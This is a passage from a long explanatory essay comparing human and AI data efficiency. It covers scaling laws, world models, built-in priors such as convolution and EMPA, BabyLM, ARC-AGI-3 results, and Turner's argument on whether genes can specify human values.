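Patel estimates that all the senses together supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, far fewer than the essay's figure, which converts to 600 trillion tokens at the same four bits each. Redundancy probably explains most of the difference, because one glance at a room is much like the next. The essay's author acknowledges that their estimate does not correct for repetition over longer periods.

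Byrnes and Patel both reply that people who lack a major sense are about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that need that sense. Byrnes includes deafblind people, and estimates that vision makes up more than 99 per cent of the brain's sensory data, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5 per cent. He says he did not double-check these figures. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language.

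If people can lose 99 per cent of their sensory data and keep their general ability, that ability cannot come from the sheer amount of data. But the remaining data may still matter. Half a per cent of the essay's total is about 1.2 × 10^13 bits, which is still about a thirteenth the size of the text collection. Touch also lets a person act on things and feel the result. Neither Byrnes nor Patel cites a study of how deafblind people learn, so it is unclear how far touch and patient teaching make up for the missing senses.

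Sensory experience could also make each word more informative. A child who hears "zebra" while looking at one already knows what animals are and only has to learn the name, whereas a text-only model has to work out the meaning from other words. Many frontier models now train on images too, and Byrnes argues that a fair comparison with sighted people should count those images.

### A larger network

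Patel estimates that the human brain has 100 trillion synapses and a frontier model has about five trillion weights. If one synapse is equivalent to one weight, the brain is 20 times larger. Larger models need less data to reach a given loss, so the brain's size could explain part of why people need so little data.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), often called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced, describes how size and data affect the loss:

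L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on new text, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so some loss, E, would remain even with unlimited weights and data. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. The paper estimates α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

Suppose a developer starts with a compute-optimal model, whose size and amount of data give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so 1 per cent more weights leaves room for about 1 per cent less data. At the optimum, a small exchange of this kind leaves the loss unchanged, which requires:

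α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term. With unlimited weights the size term disappears, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old value before the loss exceeds its starting level. Because the data term is proportional to 1/D^0.28, the amount of data can fall by a factor of:

(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

The result does not depend on A, B, E or the size of the original model. The same method gives the saving for smaller increases in size:

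| Increase in number of weights | Reduction in data for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 20-fold (Patel's estimate for the brain) | 4.5-fold |
| 100-fold | 6.0-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 7.3-fold |
| Unlimited | 8.5-fold |

Other versions of the formula give similar answers. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) estimates both exponents at 0.353, which gives a maximum saving of about sevenfold. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original analysis, disputes its estimates, but it also recovered more precise values of the original exponents, which give a maximum saving of 8.5-fold.

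The saving can be larger if the original model is not compute-optimal. Developers often train a smaller model on more data because it takes less compute to run. If they used ten times the optimal amount of data for its size, unlimited weights could reduce the data needed about 29-fold. The gap in text between people and models is far larger, at least tens of thousands-fold by most counts. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve from current models.

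### Why the formula may not apply to a brain

The calculation applies the formula far outside the conditions in which researchers tested it. Compute-optimal training uses about 20 tokens per weight. A person with 100 trillion synapses who has encountered 200 million tokens of language has 500,000 synapses per token, ten million times the compute-optimal ratio of weights to tokens. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions already get worse as the gap in computation grows between the models used to fit it and the models whose losses it predicts.

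The Chinchilla formula also assumes that a model trains on each token only once. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of several sizes this way on just 100 million tokens. The formula predicts a lower loss for larger models, but the loss rose from 4.87 with 72 million weights to 5.30 with 1.4 billion. With many passes over the same text and strong measures against memorising it, the loss fell as the models got larger, from 3.62 to 3.34.

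Those better-trained models still did not fit the Chinchilla formula, which treats the effects of size and data as separate. Extra data helped large models more than small ones, so Xu and colleagues proposed a formula in which the two effects interact. It predicted much more accurately the results for an amount of data they had held back. Repeating the calculation with their formula and a fixed number of passes gives a maximum saving of only about 2.5-fold. Their largest model had 1.4 billion weights, so this result is also a long extrapolation, but it does not suggest that the original formula understates the value of size.

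Size might matter more with a different training method. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, suggests that enormous networks trained in very large steps on small, varied datasets might generalise as people do, though he thinks his proposal is unlikely to be right. Byrnes considers the view of the brain as a huge language model coherent, but he does not believe it. Among other differences, brains keep learning throughout life, and cortical circuits look nothing like a language model's layers.

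### Getting more from the same text

Developers can also use extra computation to train harder on the text they have. Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), using 200 million tokens, about as many as Patel thinks a person encounters by adulthood. With standard methods, too many passes over the text or too large a model eventually made the loss worse, because the model memorised its training text. The researchers found that the largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero and so discourages memorising.

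They then trained several models from different random starting weights and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Five models with 1.4 billion weights each did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much data. The researchers estimate that this figure would approach 5.17 times as the number and size of the models grew without limit.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) report a larger saving in *q0*. They made up to 960 passes over 100 million tokens and saved many versions of the model. After a warm-up, each new version learned partly from the predictions of the one before, and the final system combined the most useful versions. It needed about 12.9 times less data than their baseline. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier method did worse beyond a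 moderate amount of computation. With ensembling and settings that changed with model size, the loss kept falling.

These savings have different baselines and already include much of the benefit of larger models, so multiplying them by 8.5 would be wrong. Even if a 13-fold saving carried over to frontier models, it would only reduce a 22,000-fold gap in text to about 1,700-fold.

The LessWrong essay also suggests that artificial data could give models useful priors. It cites an experiment that first trained a language model on grids of symbols that changed according to hidden rules. The model had to infer each rule, and it later learned ordinary text faster. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced a 5.4 per cent improvement in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, but the advantage disappeared when they chose better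 initial weights for both the model and its comparison.

When total computation was equal, models trained partly on artificial data never predicted new text better than models trained only on ordinary text. Repeating 100 million tokens of real text worked better than replacing some of that training with artificial patterns. When artificial training was added to the text training instead, it helped models that then saw only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens. Such training may therefore provide a small useful prior at about the scale of a child's experience, much less than the essay's author hoped for.

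### Practising in imagination

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent improves only from actions it has taken. It can get more out of the same experience by learning a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. The agent trains this model on real experience, then tries out sequences of actions inside it and adjusts its behaviour based on the predicted results. It can also replay stored experiences to learn from them more than once, or compare several predicted futures before it acts.

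The essay describes two systems that learn this way. EfficientZero V2 (2024) played 26 Atari video games with only 100,000 steps of practice on each, or about two hours of play. On a scale where the human baseline is 1, its average score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. It beat the human baseline in 15 of the games, some by a wide margin, which pulled up the average. It did very badly in others, scoring about 100 points in *Private Eye* compared with about 70,000 for a person. The hardest games tended to require long exploration with few rewards, where people can use what they already know about objects and goals.

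Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to obtain diamonds in the game *Minecraft*, a task that takes many steps, without playing the game during training. It learned a world model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then practised inside that model. It did much better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data. The world model could learn most of how the game's world behaves from video alone, so 100 hours of recordings that included the players' key presses and mouse movements were nearly enough.

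Byrnes argues that imagined practice should count as learning data. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and similar games by playing against itself, trained on about 40 million games. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the rest using its own model of the game, he would still consider the 40 million important for understanding how it learns. He adds that someone playing chess in their head notices little of their surroundings, so imagined practice replaces other experience instead of adding to it.

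World models are useful to an engineer whose robot is slow or breaks easily, because they reduce the amount of real practice it needs. They explain less of the human advantage if Byrnes is right that people don't replay experiences much faster than real life. Someone who replayed experiences at normal speed through nine hours of sleep would add only 60 per cent to 15 waking hours, so multiplying a person's experience a thousandfold would require much faster replay. One reader of the essay suggested that this might happen unconsciously, but Byrnes found that implausible.

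World models may also save little data in the work that language models currently do best. The same reader pointed out that when a model learns programming, running a program often takes less compute than predicting what it would do, and is more accurate. A world model is more useful where each real attempt is slow, expensive or dangerous.

### Choosing examples and learning from others

Better examples can also reduce the amount of data a learner needs. Suppose a learner has to find the point in a row of 1,000 switches where all the switches before it are off and all those after it are on. If it checks switches at random, with repeats, it needs about 1,500 checks on average to find the two switches on either side of that point. If it can choose which switches to check, it can check the middle one, discard half the row and repeat, which takes at most ten checks. A teacher who knows the answer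 only has to show the learner the last switch that is off and the first that is on.

This saving depends on the prior assumption that there is a single boundary. Without it, a learner would have to check all 1,000 switches and could infer nothing from the teacher's two examples about the other 998. To choose its own examples well, a learner also needs some idea of what it does not yet know.

People can look for information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, whereas a language model in pretraining receives whatever text its developers have collected. One reader of the essay expects models to need less data as developers move towards having them learn from their own attempts.

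Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, has long studied how children explore. On the podcast Mindscape, she described children as explorers and adults as exploiters, who mostly use what they think they already know. The Humanist Review's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026) presents her view of AI through three stories, about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. Gopnik considers the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and escapes its maker's control, the wrong picture of current AI. In the stone soup folk tale, travellers promise to make soup from a stone, but the villagers provide the real ingredients. Language models similarly depend on what people have written.

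Gopnik also stresses the care children get from other people. In a lecture published by UC Berkeley News (2026), she called a system that develops over time and receives care from others "the secret of human intelligence". Care gives a child time to explore without having to find food or avoid every danger. A caregiver can also name an unfamiliar animal or correct a mistake. Such names and corrections may be much more useful than the same number of words from random web pages, but Gopnik gives no figure to compare with the data gap.

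The LessWrong essay's author doubts that carefully planned teaching contributes much. Children learn most things without anything like a curriculum, and adults become fluent in a language faster by living among its speakers than by taking classes. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as much text as a child encounters, putting the training text in a planned order helped little. This is good evidence against relying on the order of lessons alone. But teachers who respond to a particular learner's misunderstandings could still help a lot, and people who live among speakers of a language often get such responses.

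### Which causes are products of evolution?

Several of these explanations depend on inherited abilities. A child gets rich visual experience because the genome builds eyes, and has a large brain because evolution enlarged the cortex. The part of each explanation that isn't inherited is what the child sees, does and hears from others during its lifetime.

| Explanation | What evolution probably supplied | What comes from experience or culture |
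|---|---|---|
| Sensory experience | Sense organs and reflexes that direct attention | The particular sights, sounds and objects |
| Brain size | A large cortex and the energy supply to run it | The skills and knowledge its connections come to hold |
| Imagined practice | The ability to predict and replay events | The contents of the world model |
| Active choice | Curiosity | Knowing which questions are worth asking |
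| Learning from others | A long childhood and an inclination to care for the young | Languages, books and what teachers know |

Only experience and culture are real alternatives to evolution as explanations for why people need so little data. Language models already share much of that culture, but have much less of the experience a child gets by acting, asking and being corrected.

Byrnes thinks people need less data mostly because they use a form of learning with world models that researchers have not yet discovered. The LessWrong essay's author expects known methods to be enough and doubts that the brain has a much better rule for adjusting its connections, since the biologically realistic rules proposed so far do not outperform standard ones on current hardware. If Byrnes is right, people still owe their advantage to evolution, because they inherit the learning method, though almost none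 of the knowledge it produces.

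## How much training data has built-in structure replaced in AI systems?

Engineers cannot yet copy the brain's way of learning, but they have given AI systems other kinds of structure. They have built it into the architecture, written it by hand as knowledge about the world, and added it through artificial data or long pretraining. Comparing these systems with less structured ones, or with people, gives a rough idea of how much data each approach saves.

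### Convolution

A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image. At each position, it multiplies each pixel under a filter by the corresponding weight and adds up the results. A filter that responds to a vertical edge in one corner therefore responds to vertical edges everywhere. Because each filter covers only a few adjacent pixels, the design also builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related.

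In the counting example, sharing one filter reduced the number of examples that suffice from about 68 million to 1,060. But those figures are only upper limits on the number needed, so they do not prove that a fully connected network needs more examples than a convolutional one. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) proved in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that on some tasks it does. A large enough fully connected network can compute anything a convolutional one can, because training could set the unneeded connections to zero and make the others equal across positions. The proof therefore had to show that standard training needs a lot of data to find those weights.

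Their simplest example shows why. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1, and the network has to report that number's sign. A network that used the same weight at every position could learn this from one example. A fully connected network starts with random weights that favour no direction, and ordinary gradient descent adds no preference of its own, so the output for a new input depends only on how closely that input lines up with each training input. If the new input's non-zero number is in a position that was always zero in training, the input lines up with none of them, and the network can only guess. With 1,000 positions, 500 training examples leave at least half the positions unseen.

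The main result uses a harder task. The input is *d* random numbers, and the network has to decide whether the first half or the second half has the larger sum of squares:

label = sign of (*x*₁² + … + *x*²_(d/2)) − (*x*²_(d/2+1) + … + *x*²_d)

A convolutional network needs a constant number of examples, however large *d* is, whereas a fully connected network needs a number that grows in proportion to *d*². Roughly, a learner with no preferred directions must learn from the data which half of the directions counts as positive, which takes *d*²/4 numbers to specify. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, *d* is 3,072 and *d*²/4 is about 2.4 million. The theorem does not give the constant of proportionality, so this figure is not an estimate of how many images a network would need. In experiments on a similar task with images of that size, convolutional networks consistently did better than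 fully connected ones.

Li and colleagues chose the task to make the difference as clear as possible. The *d*² result applies to ordinary gradient descent, but many networks are now trained with Adam, a variant that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. For methods like Adam, Li and colleagues proved only that the number of examples grows at least in proportion to *d*, on a different task that resembles recognising textures.

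### How transformers caught up

A transformer has fewer built-in assumptions about images. It cuts an image into patches and uses attention, which calculates from the patches' contents how strongly each should influence the others. Before training, a patch is about as likely to be influenced by a distant patch as by its neighbour. The Vision Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks after training on 1.3 million images, but better after training on 300 million. With that many images, a transformer can learn that neighbouring patches usually belong together, and can also learn relationships across the whole picture that a small filter would miss.

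A made-up example shows how such a reversal happens. Suppose that, after training on *n* million images, a constrained network has an error of (6 + 20/*n*)% and a flexible one has an error of (2 + 100/*n*)%.

| Training images | Constrained network's error | Flexible network's error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 10% | 22% |
| 20 million | 7% | 7% |
| 100 million | 6.2% | 3% |

How much data built-in structure saves depends on the target error. To reach an error of 10 per cent, the flexible network needs 12.5 million images and the constrained one needs 5 million, a saving of 60 per cent. At an error of 7 per cent, the built-in structure saves nothing. The constrained network can never reach 5 per cent, because its assumptions are slightly wrong.

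In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, described how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision kept building their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation eventually did much better. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in methods for discovering things rather than what people have already discovered.

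Sutton's bitter lesson relies on computation becoming cheaper, but data do not always become more plentiful. A language with few speakers has limited text, and a robot can break while collecting experience. Built-in structure is more useful in such cases. Sutton's advice is also compatible with much of what evolution may have supplied, because an inherited learning rule is a method for discovering things. His advice is a stronger objection to copying specific inborn knowledge, such as a list of dangerous animals.

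### Game knowledge written by hand

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built knowledge into a program called EMPA to find out how much of people's learning speed it could explain. EMPA assumes that a game contains objects of different kinds, that some of these are agents that chase or flee, and that things happen when objects touch. It also assumes that a player can win or lose when the last object of some kind disappears. The built-in knowledge does not specify which of these rules apply to a new game.

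EMPA learns by writing a description of the game in a small programming language and revising it to fit what has happened so far. It uses the description to simulate the result of each possible action. If it has never seen two kinds of object touch, it plans a route that will bring them together, so it collects the most informative experience.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple video games, with 20 people playing each game. Objects appeared only as plain coloured blocks, and the colours differed from player to player, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster by its looks. The players knew which keys they could press but had to work out the rules themselves. Learning efficiency was:

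κ = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

An agent that wins all five levels of a game in 500 steps scores 0.01. One that wins four of the five in 100,000 steps scores 0.000032, about 300 times less.

EMPA's efficiency was between a tenth and ten times that of people in 79 of the 90 games, and it beat them in roughly two-thirds. Double DQN, a standard reinforcement learning agent that starts with random weights, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games, more than 1,000 times in 45 and more than 10,000 times in 22. In a game where the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while Double DQN took 250,000 steps to win two and never won the rest.

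The comparison overstates how much training data the built-in knowledge would replace in a modern system. Double DQN explores at random for longer than people take to finish most of the games, and later agents with world models, such as EfficientZero, learn from far less play. The built-in knowledge was also not enough on its own, since EMPA failed in many of the games when the researchers replaced its planned exploration with mostly random exploration.

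Even with ten kinds of object, EMPA's language can describe more than 3.6 × 10^37 different games, but about 125 yes-or-no questions can identify any one of them. For that many possibilities, the bound from the counting example gives about 1,800 examples. This figure is only a rough guide because a game's steps are not independent examples, but it shows why a few hundred well-chosen steps could be enough.

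The researchers had written all 90 games in the same language that EMPA uses for its descriptions, so its prior was certain to allow the true rules. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work as well where the match is less close. EMPA had other limits:

- It could not learn to see. The program received a list of objects, their positions and their contacts instead of an image.
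- It assumed that the same contact always has the same effect, so it could not handle interactions that depend on chance.
- It could not learn by watching another player or reading instructions, which make people even faster.
- It had been tested only in small two-dimensional games, with no evidence that it could cope with a realistic three-dimensional world.

A reader of the LessWrong essay on sample efficiency cited EMPA to support the essay's argument about priors. Another replied that EMPA is not a neural network, so it cannot show what deep learning would do with the same knowledge. EMPA does show that a learner with suitable knowledge of objects and agents can match people without training on other games. The experiment cannot show where people get this knowledge, though Tsividis and colleagues attribute it to evolution, development and culture together.

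### Priors from artificial data

Because nobody can write down everything a language learner should assume, researchers can instead train a network on artificial data with useful structure and let it acquire the prior that way. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used 12 × 12 grids in which each cell holds one of ten symbols. At every step, a cell's new symbol depends on its current symbol and those of its eight neighbours. A small network with random weights sets the rule, which differs for each sequence of grids.

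A language model then reads the grids as a sequence of tokens, each representing a block of 2 × 2 cells, and predicts the next token. Because the rule is new every time, the model has to infer it from the earlier grids. The researchers left out sequences that a standard file-compression program could shrink by half or more, since these were too simple. After training the model on 164 million of these tokens, they kept most of its weights and trained it on ordinary text, mathematics or code.

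In the main experiments, the extra stage lowered perplexity by 4 to 6 per cent, and models trained with it reached the ordinary model's final score 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. The largest model had three billion weights and trained on 98 billion tokens of text. With a 1.6-fold gain, it needed about 61 billion tokens to match the ordinary model, so 164 million artificial tokens replaced about 37 billion tokens of text. The artificial data also worked better as a first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of real text.

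Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, which suggests that the model had learned to find and apply patterns from earlier in its input. The effect on reasoning was uneven. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose only from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent.

Stern and colleagues found in later experiments that the gain disappeared with better initial weights. They also showed that changing only the range from which they drew the initial weights of the layer that represents tokens improved the ordinary model's perplexity by 9 per cent, more than the artificial data had. Lee and colleagues had suggested that their own gains were not a fragile effect of initialisation because the gains persisted across model sizes and amounts of data, but they had not varied this range.

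Stern and colleagues also found that models quickly lost their ability to predict the artificial sequences once training on text began. When the researchers instead mixed 5 per cent of artificial data into every batch, the models kept the ability, but their predictions of ordinary text did not improve significantly. Stern and colleagues trained models of up to 881 million weights, so they did not test the three-billion-weight size at which Lee and colleagues saw their largest speed-up. But they found no sign that the benefit grows with scale.

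The cognitive scientists Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths (2025) chose the prior more deliberately. They started from a Bayesian model whose prior explicitly assigns a probability to every possible grammar in a family of artificial languages. They sampled many languages from this prior and used MAML, the method described earlier, to find initial weights from which a network could learn each one quickly. They called this distilling the prior into the network. The network could then learn new artificial languages from a few examples, much as the Bayesian model does. It could also train on millions of words of English, which would be impractical for the Bayesian model.

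This separates the prior from the architecture, so researchers can test a prior without designing a new kind of network. But the data saving on artificial languages depends on the new languages coming from the same family as the old ones. English only partly resembles those languages, so a large saving may not carry over to English.

Another method, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining (2025), generates artificial data from real text. According to the LessWrong essay, it finds pairs of similar documents in a collection, trains a model to write one from the other and then uses that model to write new documents. This relies on the assumption that different documents often express the same underlying idea. With the same total number of training tokens, the method achieved up to about 60 per cent of the improvement in question answering that came from having 20 times as much original text. It needs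 a large collection of real text to start with, so it cannot replace one.

### Training on as much text as a child hears

A prior should make the most difference when data are scarce, so the BabyLM Challenge, which uses child-sized collections of text, is a good place to look for useful priors. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the 2026 round, which again has tracks for 10 million and 100 million words and adds one for English, Dutch and Chinese. Models in the standard tracks may go through the text ten times, with no limit on computation (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026).

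In the 2025 round, the best system for language tasks in the 10-million-word track was a masked language model, which learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. The way it selected words to hide also changed during training. Other strong systems combined masked prediction with the ordinary method of predicting each word only from those before it. These systems improved by changing what the network had to predict, rather than by building in rules of grammar.

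Stern and colleagues trained models with 561 to 708 million weights on repeated passes through 100 million tokens. The models averaged 0.721 on BLiMP, a grammar test on which guessing scores about 0.5. Using a tenth of the computation for artificial sequences instead of text raised the average to 0.731. In these sequences, the model had to look up values it had seen earlier. The two models in *Reading Without a Reader*, which trained on 300 billion tokens, scored 0.744 and 0.805. The models differ in design and size, but a 3,000-fold increase in text seems to improve grammar scores only moderately.

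Success on a small corpus does not show that a model learns as a child does. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that with so little text, a model's behaviour depends mainly on its architecture, training algorithm and initial weights. Researchers would need separate evidence that people share the assumptions built into these. Also, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39 per cent of the text in the first round was of a kind a child might plausibly encounter, and the rest included sources such as Wikipedia.

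### Can pretraining do the work of an evolved prior?

A different test uses models that have already trained on vast amounts of data. The AI researcher François Chollet created the ARC series of puzzles in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the latest version, a set of small games played on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but receives no instructions and has to discover the goal.

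The designers limited the games to what psychologists call core knowledge, meaning basic assumptions about objects, space, simple physics and agents. Tsividis and colleagues gave EMPA similar knowledge. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys. They also checked that a million random actions would not win any level after the introductory one. People can solve every game, most of them within a few minutes.

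The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a human baseline. A system that needs twice as many actions as people gets a quarter of the credit (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026). In March 2026 the best AI models scored below 1 per cent. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 per cent on the same setup, according to Faisal (*ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

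When the models could also keep their hidden reasoning from one move to the next, scores rose to 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one such run GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could solve the games. By its measure, a pretrained model now needs less experience of a new game than a typical person does.

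The human baseline was the median number of actions among people who completed the level. ARC Prize paid its roughly 500 test players for their time and for each game they finished, not for using few actions, so people who tried to save actions might have needed fewer. Thinking does not count as an action, so a model can consider many possibilities before each move, much as an agent with a world model does.

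GPT-6 Astra's notes suggest how it managed with so few actions. It made up a compact shorthand for the game and used it to record where things were, what each control did and which moves should come next. EMPA built similar descriptions, but only because its designers had given it a language for them. A pretrained model can create such a language itself, so pretraining seems to have replaced at least part of the knowledge researchers once had to write by hand.

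### What the ARC results leave open

These models had trained on far more data than any person, including a great deal of human writing about objects, goals and games. The people who wrote that text already had human priors, so a model could have absorbed some of what people gain from evolution and childhood without going through either. In that case, pretraining copies a human prior, and pretraining on raw experience of the world might not produce the same one.

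Pretraining alone does not guarantee success either. In ARC Prize's *Results*, several smaller models do well on the older ARC puzzles but score below 6 per cent on the new games. Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 2.8 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 5.8 per cent. Model size, later training or the ability to keep track of a long game could explain the difference.

Developers may also have prepared their models for games of this type. The foundation believes this happened with the earlier ARC puzzles, by accident or on purpose. In one of its tests, Gemini 3 correctly used the puzzles' colour code, in which 3 means green, although the prompt had not mentioned it. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions and train on them. ARC-AGI-3 makes this harder because the official test uses unpublished games that the designers tried to make unlike one another.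 But a model that had practised on thousands of other unfamiliar games would still have an advantage over a person who had not, and the published scores do not show how much of the rise came from such practice.

Another objection is that ARC partly measures visual perception. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) argues that researchers should treat the original puzzles as images rather than language, using the assumptions about space that vision networks use. A person sees a grid as a picture, but a language model often receives it as a list of numbers. In a 64 × 64 grid read row by row, vertically adjacent cells are 64 numbers apart in the list, so the model has to reconstruct shapes that a person sees at once. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* similarly argues that perception matters more than planning in ARC-AGI-3.

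If this is right, the models scored below 1 per cent in March partly because they lacked a visual prior that people had, and the scores did not show that they were nearly incapable of learning new rules. The later results are then more striking, because the models overcame that disadvantage.

The foundation's 2026 contest shows how much a good setup can add. Contestants had to run their systems offline on one graphics processor, within nine hours. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, but on a different set of games from the large models. Its earlier entry, which ARC Prize (2026) describes, used a small open language model that played by writing and running Python code. Such a system combines a prior from pretraining with structure its designers built around the model.

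ARC Prize does not regard the perfect score as proof of human-level intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Learning to drive or manage a business involves chance, delayed consequences and changing goals. A model that masters a game in one session usually does not keep the skill in its weights. The results weaken Patel's argument that pretrained models are slow to learn anything new, but they are not direct evidence against his point about lasting professional skills.

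### The savings compared with the gap

The savings differ enormously, partly because each study used a different comparison.

| Structure | Compared with | Data saved on the task | What it took to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | A fully connected network, on a task chosen to show the difference | Grows with the square of the input size | A general assumption about images |
| Hand-built game knowledge | An agent starting from random weights, in 90 games | Over 1,000-fold in half the games | A language that researchers designed to describe such games |
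| Cellular automata | Ordinary training on text | 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold, or none with better initial weights | 164 million artificial tokens |
| Pretraining | People, in ARC-AGI-3 | About half the actions people need | Trillions of tokens, mostly from people |

Hand-built structure has cut the training data needed by a factor of a thousand or more where researchers could describe the whole range of possible tasks in advance. That is roughly enough to explain the gap between people and machines in simple games. Nobody has such a description for language, and the measured savings there are small. Even if the 1.6-fold gain from cellular automata held up for frontier models, it would reduce a 22,000-fold gap in text only to about 14,000-fold.

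Pretraining gives a much broader prior, but it only moves the use of data to an earlier stage, as the genome-like code does. The prior is useful for tasks similar to ones people have already written about or recorded. The data for such a prior may not exist for a robot in an unfamiliar environment or a language with little text, and this is where built-in assumptions about space, objects or grammar can still help most.

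## What does the answer change for AI alignment?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Alignment researchers often reason from human evolution. Some ask how evolution gave people their values and whether developers could do something similar for an AI. Others use the speed at which human abilities grew to predict how suddenly AI could improve. Both lines of reasoning depend on whether evolution supplied finished knowledge, inborn rewards or a way of learning.

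### Can genes specify what people value?

Most people fear death, love their families and resent cheats. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that the genome cannot build in such values directly, because they concern concepts each person has to learn.

He starts with an engineering problem. Suppose developers want an AI to value trees. The AI will probably form a concept of a tree during training, but nobody knows beforehand which of its circuits will hold that concept, so developers can't write a rule in advance that reads the AI's beliefs and rewards it when there are more trees. The same problem arises for the genome with death, because the genome would have to specify a circuit that detects thoughts about death before the person's brain has formed the concept.

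Sensory signals are easier for the genome to use, because development puts them in predictable places. A genome could specify a detector for cute faces that connects to the nerve cells leaving the eye and triggers a reward. Turner concludes that the genome supplies fairly simple machinery, such as rewards like this one, learning rules and a rough architecture, and that adult values develop from it through experience. This fits Byrnes's account of an inborn steering subsystem that trains the rest of the brain, but Turner's argument does not depend on the cortex learning entirely from scratch.

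Turner uses the example of people born blind to argue against the idea that a concept forms in the same place in everyone, where an inborn circuit could find it. Blind people's brains divide up the work very differently, so their concept of a person probably forms somewhere else. A circuit tied to the usual place would miss it, yet blind people still care about others. This counts against a detector that depends on one location, but an inborn circuit might find the concept by other means. Turner put the chance that the genome can detect several such thoughts at about 8 per cent, and later lowered it to 3 per cent.

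### How an inborn circuit could find a learned concept

Readers of the essay suggested several other means. One, which its proposer calls proxy matching, works like imprinting. A crude inborn preference keeps a chick near its parent until a learned circuit can recognise that parent and take over. The inborn preference only has to be roughly right for a short time, but the process can go wrong, as when a chick imprints on a person or a glider.

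Turner replies that imprinting starts from things the chick can see, so the genome never has to locate a hidden concept. He cannot think of a comparable signal that would reliably pick out the thought that someone is cheating.

Another reader pointed out that animals had circuits for hunger, danger and reproduction long before they had a large cortex. As the cortex learns to predict signals from the body, its concepts become linked to those older circuits. For example, the thought of an armed stranger can trigger a bodily fear response. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the older circuits have useful access to abstract concepts.

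A third suggestion does not require the genome to specify where a concept will form. The genome could in effect encode a few compressed pictures of trees, and a circuit could later connect to whichever neuron responded to them most strongly. The reader who proposed this meant to show that a short description can identify a concept wherever it forms, and does not think brains literally work this way.

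All three proposals use a crude signal to pick out a learned concept. Turner accepts that this can work when the signal comes from the senses, so the remaining disagreement is about how abstract a concept such signals can pick out. They work well for parents and predators, but it is less clear that they work for fairness or status.

### What the compression results add

Some people argue against detailed inborn values based only on the size of the genome. One such argument, in a comment on *The heritability of human values*, evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller's critique of Turner's approach, compares about 25,000 genes with some 100 trillion synapses. The commenter estimates that describing the brain's inborn rewards would take perhaps thousands of lines of simplified code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions.

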